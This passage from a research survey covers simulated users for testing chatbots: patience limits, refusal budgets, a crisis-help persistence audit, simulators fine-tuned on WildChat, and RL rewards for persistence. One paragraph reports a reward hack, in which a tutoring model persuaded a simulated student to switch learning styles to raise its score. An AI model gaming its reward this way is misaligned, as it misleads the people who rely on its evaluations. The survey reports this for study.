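| "What is your order number?" | Refund: requested. On top of it: answer the question | "It's 4417." |
| "That order is past our 30-day limit, but I can offer you a voucher." | Refund: refused once. Voucher: ruled out. Now allowed: leak | "A voucher's no use to me. It started leaking after a week or so." |
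| "Sorry to hear that! Our care guide has tips on leaks." | Refund: still open, no new refusal. Held back: email | "I don't want to fix it, I want the refund." |
| "I'm afraid I can't make an exception to the limit." | Refund: refused twice. Now allowed: email | "I emailed you on day 28 and nobody answered." |
| "I understand, but the decision stands. The voucher is still available." | Refund: refused three times. Voucher: ruled out. Held back: nothing | Not determined by the brief |

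A simulator without a record is most likely to go off course when the assistant offers the care guide. Because the message sounds helpful and contains no refusal, a cooperative model might thank the assistant and ask about descaling. The hidden state prevents this because it records that the refund is still open, and the guide does not settle it. It also keeps the customer from mentioning the email before the assistant refuses a second time.

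A hidden goal specifies what the user wants, but not how long or how strongly the user pursues it. In the last row, the customer has no facts left to reveal and no rule to follow. She could ask a fourth time, threaten a bad review or close the window, and any of these would be consistent with wanting a refund and refusing a voucher.

The systems above differ in when a refused customer stops asking, mostly as a by-product of how they track goals. Mehri and colleagues score the refund as a success once the customer has made a sufficient attempt, so she gains nothing by asking again. In ARGUS, a main task stays on the stack until the user explicitly completes it or a conditional rule changes it, so without such a rule the same customer would keep asking until the conversation ran out of turns. Neither outcome is based on evidence about how long real customers keep trying. A designer who wants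 her to give up after the third refusal has to add a separate limit on her patience.

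## How do refusal budgets and patience limits work?

A designer can limit how many times the shop can refuse a simulated customer before she leaves, or how many alternatives she will turn down before she accepts one. In the kettle conversation, the assistant refuses the refund three times and makes three offers, two of the voucher and one of the care guide. A customer with a limit of three refusals leaves at the end with nothing. A customer who will decline only two offers accepts the voucher in the assistant's last message, unless her brief rules it out.

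A limit on refusals suits tests of whether the assistant keeps a rule, because it gives the assistant a set number of chances to break it. A limit on declined offers suits an assistant that is supposed to steer the user, because the tester can see whether it keeps trying, changes its approach or gives up.

"Refusal budget" is a descriptive label for both limits, not an established term. Nepal and colleagues call their series of user refusals a "refusal ladder", and other researchers write about a user's "patience".

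### Ten scripted refusals

The simplest budget is a fixed script. In a September 2026 audit, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. The user opened with one of 15 disclosures of suicidal thoughts, which clinicians on the team had prepared at three levels of severity. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a therapist or a friend, the user declined with the next of ten prepared lines. The first was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and the later ones were no angrier. The refusals ended when a reply contained no recommendation, or after the tenth refusal. The user then asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history, whatever the chatbot said.

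During each conversation, a language model from a company not under test judged whether each reply recommended outside help, and its judgments determined how many refusals each chatbot met. It was instructed to answer yes in doubtful cases, and even a passing mention of a helpline counted. A second model coded the replies afterwards and agreed with the first on 98.6% of them. The second model found a recommendation in 11% of the replies that had ended a series, but counting each of these as one more refusal changed no chatbot's average by more than 0.21.

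The audit measures the chatbot's persistence rather than the user's, by counting the refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. Averages ranged from 0.01 (Claude Opus 5.5) to 9.94 (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Eight chatbots gave up after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but in 27.4% of all conversations the chatbot still recommended help after the tenth. Severity made less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user disclosed an intention to act than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version gave up sooner.

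In 27.4% of conversations, the chatbot persisted through all ten scripted refusals and might have stopped at the eleventh or never. Three chatbots account for 60% of these conversations, so the limit mainly hides differences among the most persistent. It did not affect seven others, which never persisted through all ten. Nepal and colleagues used five refusals in their first pilot and extended the script to ten before collecting their data.

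The count also leaves out what happened later, so it barely distinguishes a chatbot that postpones its recommendation from one that drops it for good. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average, but it asked about the user's safety in every reply during the series of refusals. In 76% of its conversations, it recommended outside help again after the user changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also among the least persistent chatbots, but it repeated the recommendation after a change of subject in only 1.3% of its conversations.

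A fixed script has the advantage of putting the same pressure on every chatbot, whereas a prompted simulator's persistence can depend on how the assistant words its replies. But nothing can persuade the scripted user. If one chatbot asks what makes it hard to call a helpline and another repeats the number, both receive the same next line. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about such barriers, and the script contained no answer for those that did. The audit therefore shows how long chatbots keep recommending help, but not whether any way of recommending it works. Nepal and colleagues point out that real people soften, explain or reverse their refusals. Real people can also leave, so the averages do not show how many recommendations a real person would see.

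Another difficulty is that the user's second refusal always included the line "you're the only one I can actually talk to". If a chatbot gave up at that point, the cause could have been the number of refusals or those particular words. Shuffling the order of the refusals would separate the two.

### Patience that runs down

A budget can also depend on what the assistant does. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built one into Drift-Bench++, a test of shopping and customer-service agents whose users give incomplete or mistaken instructions. The user starts with a patience of $b_0 = 10m$, where $m$ is a multiplier between 0.7 and 1.2 that depends on the user's persona. Each action $a_t$ by the assistant then has a cost:

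$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c(a_t).$$

A question uses 2 points, a proposed solution the user rejects uses 4, and a malformed message uses 1. Work that does not involve the user, such as searching the catalogue, uses none. The five personas come from a psychological classification of decision-making styles.

| Persona | Starting patience | Questions the user can afford | Chance of withholding a valid answer |
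|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 12 | 6 | 0% |
| Rational | 10 | 5 | 0% |
| Intuitive | 9 | 4 | 10% |
| Avoidant | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Spontaneous | 7 | 3 | 5% |

Suppose an assistant asks a rational user two questions, which leaves 6 points. It then proposes the wrong kettle, which leaves 2, and asks one more question, which leaves none. The assistant can now learn nothing more, but the user doesn't walk away. The assistant must submit its best answer, which may still be right. The limit was tight enough to matter, since with rational users, assistants that asked questions finished their shopping tasks with an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points left, about enough for one more question.

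Falling patience can also change what the user wants. When patience reaches certain levels, the user has a 60% chance of adding, dropping or replacing a requirement, or switching to another task, without announcing the change. Dropping a requirement is similar to how some real customers narrow a request before giving up on it.

These users lose patience with questions and mistakes, but not with refusals. A designer adapting the method would have to decide how much patience each kind of refusal uses up. If a flat refusal took away 4 points and one with a reason took away 2, a customer with 10 points would leave at the third flat refusal but could tolerate five explained ones. These values would be guesses unless someone estimated them from real conversations. The settings in Drift-Bench++ are not estimates of real people's patience either, and Zhang and colleagues describe the personas as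 conditions for stress tests.

Patience in Drift-Bench++ never recovers, whereas a real user might warm to an assistant that improves. The nearest evidence is about trust rather than patience. In a study reported in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read accounts of an AI agent that sometimes respected a user's wish to approve its actions and sometimes ignored it. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent began to ignore the wish, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting it. The participants were judging someone else's experience, but the result still gives a designer who lets patience recover some reason to make the recovery smaller than the loss.

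### Rules decide and the model writes

The language model in Drift-Bench++ has no say in when patience runs out. That is the job of a state machine, a program that records the current state of the conversation and uses fixed rules to move to the next one. It keeps track of the user's goal, what the user has revealed and how much patience is left. When the assistant asks a question, the process is as follows:

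1. The language model works out which of the user's requirements the question is about. It sees general types of requirement, but not the hidden values.
2. The program determines whether the user answers, using the persona's settings and a random draw.
3. If the user answers, the program gives the model the information it may reveal.
4. The model puts the decision into words.
5. A separate check reads the finished message and credits the assistant only with information that the message really contains.

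The random draws come from fixed seeds, so chance does not make the procedure unrepeatable.

Having the program make the decision and the model write the message is useful for simulating resistance because it keeps the model's tendency to be helpful from affecting the decision. If the program has determined that a customer declines the voucher, the model only has to word the refusal. It could still write one so polite that it reads as agreement, so the finished message needs checking too.

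The rules also limit how often the user can decline. An avoidant user withholds half of all valid answers, but must answer if the assistant asks about the same requirement twice in a row or four times in total. This limit is meant to keep the tasks solvable rather than to imitate people. A simulated user who declines redirections could follow a similar rule, such as accepting the fourth offer.

A state machine for refusals would still need a model to recognise them. If that model misread a request for the order number as a refusal, the program would deduct patience and the customer would leave too early. The personas have passed only a limited check of realism. Judges who saw only the users' messages identified the right persona far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. The settings therefore produce recognisably different users, but these may not resemble any real customer.

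### Exactly three requests, or three on average

A patience limit can be fixed or random. In this invented example, two simulated users each make three requests on average if the assistant always refuses. The first gives up after three refusals. The second makes one request and, after each refusal, asks again with probability 2/3. The assistant gives in to each request with probability 0.10, independently of earlier requests.

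The first user finds a failure in $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$ of conversations. For the second, let $F$ be the probability that the assistant gives in at some point. It gives in to the first request with probability 0.10. Otherwise the user continues with probability 2/3 and faces the same situation again, so

$$F = 0.10 + 0.90 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times F,$$

which gives $F = 25\%$.

| | Always three requests | Continues with probability 2/3 |
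|---|---|---|
| Average requests if the assistant never gives in | 3 | 3 |
| Average requests if it gives in with probability 0.10 | 2.71 | 2.5 |
| Conversations with a failure | 27.1% | 25% |
| Conversations that reach a tenth request if it never gives in | 0% | 2.6% |

The failure rates are close because both equal 0.10 times the average number of requests. If an assistant is equally likely to give in at any point, the developer's choice of simulated user hardly affects the failure rate.

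The choice matters much more if the assistant becomes more likely to give in as the conversation goes on. Suppose it refuses three requests and always gives in to the fourth. The user with a fixed limit of three never makes a fourth request, so the measured failure rate is zero. The other user makes a fourth request in $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, of conversations, and the assistant gives in every time.

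However, random limits are inefficient for exploring long conversations. If the assistant never gives in, the second user needs about 38 conversations and 115 requests, on average, to reach a tenth request once. A user with a fixed limit of ten gets there in one conversation. The longer fixed limit is better for finding late failures, but it does not measure how many people would get that far.

### When another message seems worthwhile

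The user in this example is equally likely to stop after every refusal, but patience may also wear thin as a conversation goes on. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used a rule of this kind to train an assistant that asks about details missing from a request for an image. Before the conversation starts, the simulator draws the number of questions $p$ that the user will answer, according to

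$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad b = 1, \dots, B,$$

where $B$ is the largest number of questions allowed and $\alpha = 1.5$. If $B$ is 10, the user stops after the first answer with a probability of 3%. A user who gives a fifth answer stops there with a probability of 13%, and one who gives a ninth stops there with a probability of 49%. The value of $\alpha$ was a rough choice rather than an estimate from data. Because the draw comes first, nothing the assistant says can change the user's patience.

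Pranav M R and colleagues then compared the trained assistant with the untrained one in a study of 76 people. In each of six rounds, a participant saw a picture and wrote a request for an image to match it. The assistant could ask up to 15 questions, and the participant could stop answering at any time. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the resulting images were closer to the original picture with the trained assistant. Under the impatience rule, the two averages would have been the same, because each assistant kept asking until the participant stopped.

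Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, and continue while something important is missing. Their patience would then depend on what they expect from another exchange. The researchers formed this hypothesis after the experiment. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer, so participants may instead have stopped earlier because each question took more work.

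A fixed allowance of effort does not fit the results well, though. Conversations with the trained assistant contained more words (267 against 195), yet the rounds were shorter (440 seconds against 534), so participants did not simply stop after a set number of questions, words or seconds. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary how useful the questions are while keeping their length the same.

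The rule showed no benefit in training either. In tests with impatient simulated users, where the assistant asked one question for each missing detail, an assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for one trained with patient users.

Nobody in this study faced a refusal. If the hypothesis also holds for refusals, a customer keeps asking as long as she thinks that another attempt might work. A simple version of this rule is that she asks again when

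$$q_t V > k,$$

where $q_t$ is her estimate of the chance that the next request succeeds, $V$ is the value of the refund and $k$ is the effort of writing. Suppose that the refund is worth £30 to her and each message costs her £1 of effort, so she continues while her estimate is above 3.3%. She starts at 20% and halves her estimate after every firm refusal. She then asks at 20%, 10% and 5%, and leaves when the estimate drops to 2.5%. If the second refusal is hesitant ("I can't normally do that") and leaves her estimate unchanged, she asks four times.

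Under this rule, a hesitant assistant faces more requests than a firm one. A limit set in advance, whether fixed at three or drawn at random, would hide that difference. The student insisted again after ChatGPT had reversed itself, which suggests that some people do respond to signs of hesitation, but one student is not enough to set the numbers in the rule.

### Choosing a limit

A fixed budget is enough when the aim is to compare assistants under the same pressure, for example to see which ones give in within ten requests. The limit should be high enough for most assistants to change their behaviour before the script ends. If the wording of the refusals might matter, the designer should also vary their order.

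When the result depends on how the user reacts, the budget has to depend on the assistant's reply. A developer who wants to know whether an explained refusal works better than a flat one learns little from a simulated user who treats them alike, and an assistant trained with that user gets no benefit from explaining itself well. Testing a redirection also requires a user who can accept it, so simulated therapy clients are given levels of receptivity. To estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use, developers need simulated users who stop at the same rates as real users.

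The two kinds of budget can also be used together. Suppose an assistant tested with a fixed limit of ten refuses the first nine requests but gives in to the tenth 40% of the time. If 2.6% of users would make a tenth request, about 1% of conversations would end with the assistant giving in at that point.

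## What does fine-tuning on real users' messages teach a simulator?

A user language model learns to write the user's messages from recorded conversations, which show whether each person asked again, changed the subject or left. By contrast, a designer who sets a patience limit has to guess the number.

### Reversing the roles

Naous and colleagues use three steps to train a model to play the user. First, a language model summarises what the user wanted in each logged conversation. A program then splits the conversation into training examples, one for each user message and one for the end, where the correct output is a special marker meaning that the user has left. Finally, SFT trains the simulator to produce each user message, or the marker, from the summary and the conversation up to that point.

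In one conversation from the training data of *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the user wants to turn a website into a PDF. The conversation contains two user messages and therefore gives three examples.

| Input | Output to learn |
|---|---|
| The intent | A request for the website as a PDF |
| The intent, the request and the assistant's list of steps | "Can you do that for me?" |
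| All of this and the assistant's apology that it can't, because it only handles text | The end marker |

The last example teaches the model how to react to a refusal, and the reaction here is to leave.

Written out for whole conversations, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{K_i+1}\log p_\theta(u_{i,t}\mid z_i, h_{i,t}).$$

Conversation $i$ has $K_i$ user messages and intent $z_i$. The user's $t$-th message is $u_{i,t}$, and $u_{i,K_i+1}$ is the end marker. The history $h_{i,t}$ contains everything both sides wrote before $u_{i,t}$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives $u_{i,t}$ the probability $p_\theta$. The assistant's messages appear only in $h_{i,t}$, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to write them.

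This loss trains the model to leave as often as people do. Suppose that 100 people meet the same refusal and 60 of them leave. If the model gives the end marker probability $q$, these decisions add $-60\log q - 40\log(1-q)$ to the loss. This is smallest when $q = 0.6$, so a well-fitted simulator would also leave 60% of the time. If that rate held after every refusal and everyone who stayed asked again, only about 1% of simulated users would make a sixth request ($0.4^5$). When a test needs long conversations, this simulator therefore has the same drawback as a random patience limit. A designer can forbid the end marker, but then has to choose a limit.

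The loss also gives much more weight to wording than to the decision to leave. It includes a log-probability term for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 30-token message adds 30 terms, while leaving adds only one. A model can therefore reduce its loss considerably by imitating people's style, even if it remains poor at judging when they give up.

### UserLM-8B

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B on WildChat, starting with 478,498 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They removed near-duplicates, many of which came from copied prompt templates (one template appeared in 81,196 conversations). They also split the data by user, so that nobody in the test data appeared in the training data. This left 343,951 conversations for training, which gave 1,047,930 examples. Each conversation supplies one example of an ending, so about a third of the examples teach the model to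 end the conversation.

GPT-4o wrote the intents as broad summaries. In early experiments, a simulator with no intent was hard to steer towards a task, and one with a fully detailed intent just repeated the intent.

UserLM-8B started from a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. When the researchers started from an assistant model instead, the simulator held to its question slightly more often (98% against 95%), but it sounded much less human and was worse at ending conversations, so holding to a goal and sounding like a person are evidently separate skills.

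The researchers' tests differ in how much they say about redirection:

| Test | UserLM-8B | GPT-4o as user | Relevance to redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds to its question when the assistant proposes another subject | 95% | 71% | Direct |
| Keeps to the user's role when the assistant asks it for the answer | 94% | 39% | Indirect |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1 score out of 100) | 63.5 | 1.4 | Covers leaving, but not leaving after refusals in particular |
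| Writes first messages that an AI detector takes for human (average confidence) | 80% | 3% | None |
| Varies its vocabulary between first messages | 95% | 74% | None |

The 95% score on the first test is less informative than it looks because the assistant only says that it is unsure, which is milder than a refusal, and the simulator writes only one reply. The test also has no human score for comparison. Real people who asked who sang a certain song might accept a new subject 5% of the time or 30%, so a higher score is not necessarily more realistic.

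The test of endings uses teacher forcing, which means the simulator reads a real conversation up to some point and produces only the next user message or the end marker. Predicting when someone will leave is hard even with a real conversation to read. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models read 735 WildChat conversations and predict after each reply whether the user would disengage. GPT 5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. Every conversation had eight turns, so a random choice of turn would have been right 12.5% of the time.

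Naous and colleagues also ran complete simulated conversations, ten for each of 65 mathematics and programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 57.4% when UserLM-8B played the user, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o and 73.2% for GPT-4o-mini in that role. They attribute the drop of about 17 points to UserLM-8B simulating users more realistically, with more varied pace and wording.

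Realism may not explain the whole drop. UserLM-8B passed on about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the prompted simulators, and an assistant can't meet a requirement it isn't given. UserLM-8B also added its own demands more often than GPT-4o (44% against 1%). Some real users do this too, but nobody measured how often people would do it on these tasks.

This experiment reveals little about persistence after a refusal. The researchers did not let UserLM-8B give up and end the conversation, and they discarded any message that repeated an earlier one word for word.

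### Training an assistant with more human users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tests simulators by their effect on the assistants trained with them. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 268,636 WildChat conversations to make a simulator called SFTUser-14B. They then trained copies of one small assistant with the same RL method and the same LLM judges scoring the conversations, varying only the simulated user.

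In the main experiment, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two anonymous assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Choices won by the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with SFTUser-14B, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with SFTUser-14B, against trained with a prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
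| Trained with a prompted simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Practice with the prompted simulator brought no detectable benefit. But conversations with SFTUser-14B also opened with a real person's message, while this prompted simulator wrote its own. A comparison on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations, largely removes this difference. The assistant trained with SFTUser-14B won 60.0% of comparisons there against one trained with a prompted user that also started from real opening messages, so the later messages must have mattered too.

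The researchers also varied the size of the simulator. The table shows how often the resulting assistant beat the original one on WildBench.

| Simulator's parameters | Prompted simulator | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Not tested | 67.9% |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| 32 billion | 63.3% | 75.0% |

The researchers' explanation is that a larger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model more accurately learns the range of things people write. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token of real text, supports the claim about fine-tuned models. It fell from 4.85 for the smallest fine-tuned simulator to 4.01 for the largest. But the contrast is slightly less sharp than the researchers suggest. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the larger prompted simulator won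 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so size may have helped prompted simulators a little too.

The study shows that SFTUser-14B is a better simulated user for training a writing assistant, but it does not isolate the effect of persistence. The participants had harmless goals and had to stay for at least five turns, so their choices can't show whether the assistant had learned to deal with people who keep asking after a refusal.

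### Sounding human and staying on course

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports how these simulators behave in whole conversations. Each simulator received 2,000 intents from WildChat, each with one to seven parts, and could send up to six messages per conversation.

| | UserLM-8B | SFTUser-14B | GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that at least one of three detectors took for human | 50% | 41% | 10% | 100% |
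| Parts of the goal the user mentioned | 64% | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| Conversations the user ended | 38% | 66% | 50% | 100% (by definition) |
| Messages unrelated to any part of the goal | 31% | 32% | 4% | 7% |
| Messages that only repeated earlier information | 24% | 10% | 45% | 33% |

The fine-tuned simulators sound far more human than the prompted one, but nearly a third of their messages have nothing to do with the goal, and they can end the conversation before they have said what they want. They do worse on longer goals. UserLM-8B mentioned 88% of a one-part goal but 47% of a seven-part goal, whereas real users mentioned almost all of both.

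Real users repeated themselves more often than the fine-tuned simulators and less often than GPT-5.6-Sol. These figures don't distinguish repeating information from asking again after a refusal. Still, a simulator that rarely repeats itself in ordinary conversation is unlikely to keep making a refused request for as long as a determined person would.

The UserLM-2.0 team made this comparison. Their rival simulator adds RL to fine-tuning to keep the simulated user on task. They also chose the criteria, and their own model does well on them. But the gap between the older simulators and real users is large enough that somewhat different criteria would probably not remove it.

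UserLM-8B's score of 95% in the diversion test is consistent with these results, because the test only required it to remember one question and write one message. In a whole conversation, the simulator also reads its own earlier messages. During training, the earlier user messages always came from a real person pursuing a goal, so the simulator had little practice in returning to a goal after drifting from it.

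*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* warns that a simulator may also become unrealistic when an assistant behaves unlike those in its training data. SFTUser-14B was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, so its reactions to a newer assistant that refuses differently are partly extrapolation. The researchers propose starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few more turns, which limits how much errors can build up. For refusals, this would mean starting just before or just after a recorded refusal.

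### When the intent reveals the outcome

Another difficulty is that the intent usually summarises the whole conversation, including what happened after any refusal. Suppose a real customer asks for a refund, is refused and takes a voucher. A careless summary might describe her as wanting "a refund or a voucher". The simulator would then learn that customers take vouchers when their intent mentions one, but not how a redirection changes someone's mind.

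Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues call this general problem look-ahead bias in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026). In their example, a shopping assistant recommends one of two items at random. People buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of the users in the logs buy. A developer labels each logged user as a buyer or a non-buyer and trains a simulator on these labels. If a new assistant always recommends the better item, real users would buy 80% of the time, but simulated users with labels in the logged proportions would still buy only 50% of the time.

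A label such as "gives up easily" could mislead in the same way. Users given this label may have given up because the logged assistant refused them curtly, and the simulator would then give up just as quickly with an assistant that explained its refusals. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only information fixed before the conversation, or updating the user's state turn by turn from what has happened so far.

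The broad intents used to train UserLM-8B should reveal less than labels of this kind. The PDF example uses the same type of intent, and its summary gives the user's original goal without hinting at the refusal or the user's departure.

### What filtering removes

A simulator can learn only the reactions in its training data. SFTUser-14B was trained on a version of WildChat without the conversations that automated moderation tools had flagged as toxic. UserLM-8B probably was too, since its initial dataset had almost the same number of English conversations as that version.

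*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes heavier filtering for UserLM-2.0, which Microsoft researchers built. They started with the 3,199,860 conversations in the non-toxic part of WildChat-4.8M, a larger release from which the toxicity filter had already removed 1.54 million conversations, or about a third. They then removed conversations that were not in English, relied on templates, contained certain toxic words or had only one user message, which left 199,249.

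None of these studies measured how filtering changes the record of what people do after a refusal, so its effects are partly inferred. The clearest effect comes from dropping single-message conversations. This removes everyone who left when their opening request was refused, because they wrote only one message, and keeps everyone who wrote again. Fine-tuning then teaches the model that nobody leaves when their opening request is refused, although it can still learn from people who left after a later refusal.

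The filter was sensible because the researchers wanted to simulate conversations with several turns. But it removed the conversations a designer needs to estimate how many people give up immediately. Kireyev's estimates of how refusals affect leaving depend on such conversations.

The toxicity filter probably removes angry users in two ways. An insult after a refusal can make the filter discard the whole conversation, including the polite request that started it. Assistants also tend to refuse the kinds of request that moderation tools flag, such as those for sexual or violent material. The remaining data would contain fewer refusals and milder reactions to them. The size of this loss is unknown, and many of the flagged conversations may have contained no refusal or anger.

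Filtering out templates may remove some persistent users too, because people who want to get round an assistant's safeguards often copy prompts that have worked for others.

These filters distort different aspects of persistence. Removing single-message conversations makes the simulator too likely to continue after a first refusal. Removing toxic conversations probably leaves it with too few examples of people who become angry or press hard for something the assistant won't provide. The simulated user could then reply to almost every refusal, but more politely than many real people would.

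A developer could measure the loss by having a model find the refusals in both the kept and discarded conversations, then comparing how many people left, asked again or became abusive. Keeping single-message conversations that end in a refusal would bring back many of the people who gave up at once. Angry users are harder to add back, because a simulator trained on their messages may also learn to produce abuse that has nothing to do with a refusal. Developers can instead write the missing reactions themselves, as researchers do when they rewrite counselling sessions to make the client more resistant.

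## How does reinforcement learning reward persistence?

If the logs contain too few determined users, a developer can use reinforcement learning to train the simulator on its own replies instead of writing the missing replies by hand. Someone still has to decide what earns a high score.

### One training step

Suppose the assistant has just refused the refund and offered a voucher. The simulator writes four different replies to the same conversation, and a judge scores each one for persistence from 0 to 1. The replies and scores in this example are invented.

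| The customer's reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "OK, how do I use the voucher?" | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| "Is there really no way to get a refund?" | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| "A voucher's no use to me. I want my money back." | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| "I'm not leaving until you refund me, and everyone will hear about this." | 0.8 | 1.34 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train a model on mathematics problems. GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group. If reply $i$ has score $r_i$, its advantage is

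$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. Here the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.3^2+0.1^2+0.1^2+0.3^2)/4} \approx 0.224$, so the last reply gets $0.3/0.224 \approx 1.34$. (Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 under the root, which shrinks the advantages to about ±1.16 and ±0.39 but keeps their order.)

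Training then changes the model's parameters to make replies with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon_1,\, 1+\epsilon_2)\,A_i\big),$$

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the two limits counts as the nearest limit. *MIMESIS*, whose simulator learned difficult behaviour with GRPO, uses limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token in a good reply has become 1.28 times as likely, making it more likely still brings no further benefit until the model has written new replies. These limits keep each step small, but the small steps add up, and the *MIMESIS* simulator took 500 of them.

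In this example, training reinforces the threatening reply most, whether or not a real customer would write it. Every token in that reply gets the same advantage, so training makes both the useful part (she still wants the refund) and the theatrical part more likely.

Training also sets no level of persistence as enough. Suppose that after many steps the four replies score 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. The push towards insistence stops only when every reply in the group gets the same score.

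Fine-tuning on real messages teaches a simulator to leave as often as people do, say after 60% of refusals, but reinforcement learning does not. Suppose that a judge scores asking again at $r_a$ and leaving at $r_l$, and that the simulator asks again with probability $q$. Its average score is

$$q\,r_a + (1-q)\,r_l = r_l + q\,(r_a - r_l).$$

This is linear in $q$, so if asking again scores even slightly higher, the best value is $q = 1$ and the ideal simulator never leaves. Training usually ends before the model reaches that extreme, and some developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but neither measure makes 60% the target. With a score of this kind, developers have to create the variety through the briefs, by instructing some simulated customers to leave and others to stay.

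### Staying in character

The simplest way to reward persistence is to treat giving way as breaking character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for three roles: a chat partner with a life story, a student who prefers one of 27 learning styles, and a patient whose mental health condition is given by one of 100 generated descriptions.

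Models prompted to play users tended to abandon the role under mild pressure. For example, simulated patients with depression became cheerful after a few turns of counselling. In earlier work, a model being trained to teach learned to persuade the simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. This earned the model a high score without making it a better teacher, a form of reward hacking that was possible because the simulated student did not resist redirection.

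Abdulhai and colleagues define three measures of consistency. Let $P$ be the user's brief, $u_1, \dots, u_T$ the user's messages, and $J(x,y)$ the verdict of an LLM judge, which is 1 if $y$ is consistent with $x$ and 0 if not. The measures are

$$C_{\text{brief}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P,u_t),$$

$$C_{\text{lines}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(u_i,u_t),$$

$$C_{\text{questions}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k}).$$

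$C_{\text{brief}}$ is the share of messages that fit the brief. For $C_{\text{lines}}$, a message scores 0 if it contradicts any earlier message. For $C_{\text{questions}}$, a model answers $K$ questions about the user, such as "Would she accept a voucher?", once from the brief ($a_k$) and again after each turn from the conversation so far ($\hat a_{t,k}$). This last measure can detect a gradual change of attitude even when no single message contradicts the brief.

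When a small Gemma model played the student, 93% of its messages agreed with its earlier ones, but only 51% fitted the brief. A student who adopts the teacher's preferred style can depart from the brief and still be consistent from then on. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore trained the simulator by rewarding each message for fitting the brief. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that compares a reply's score with a learned prediction of that score instead of with the scores of a group of alternatives.

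The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they trained. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the gains are relative increases over these scores, since a gain of 20.6 percentage points would put the student above 100%.

| Role | Messages that fit the brief before RL | Reported gain | Implied share after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 62% | 58.5% | 98% |
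| Student | 82% | 20.6% | 99% |
| Patient | 66% | 37.6% | 90% |

On these figures, the share of the patient's messages that were inconsistent fell from about 34% to 10%, and the other two roles almost stopped contradicting their briefs. Abdulhai and colleagues summarise the improvement as a drop in inconsistency of more than 55%. PPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning in all three roles, and the trained simulators stayed in character in long conversations.

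The evaluation used the same measure as the reward, so a high score is unsurprising. However, the judge's verdicts on whether a message fitted the brief matched those of human raters in 90% of cases for the student, 88% for the patient and 75% for the chat partner.

The larger problem is that the method may penalise justified changes of mind, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. If a patient's brief describes hopelessness and a skilled counsellor gives her some hope, her next message may no longer fit the brief. The method therefore suits a simulated customer who should not take a voucher under any circumstances, but not one whose decision depends on how the assistant treats her.

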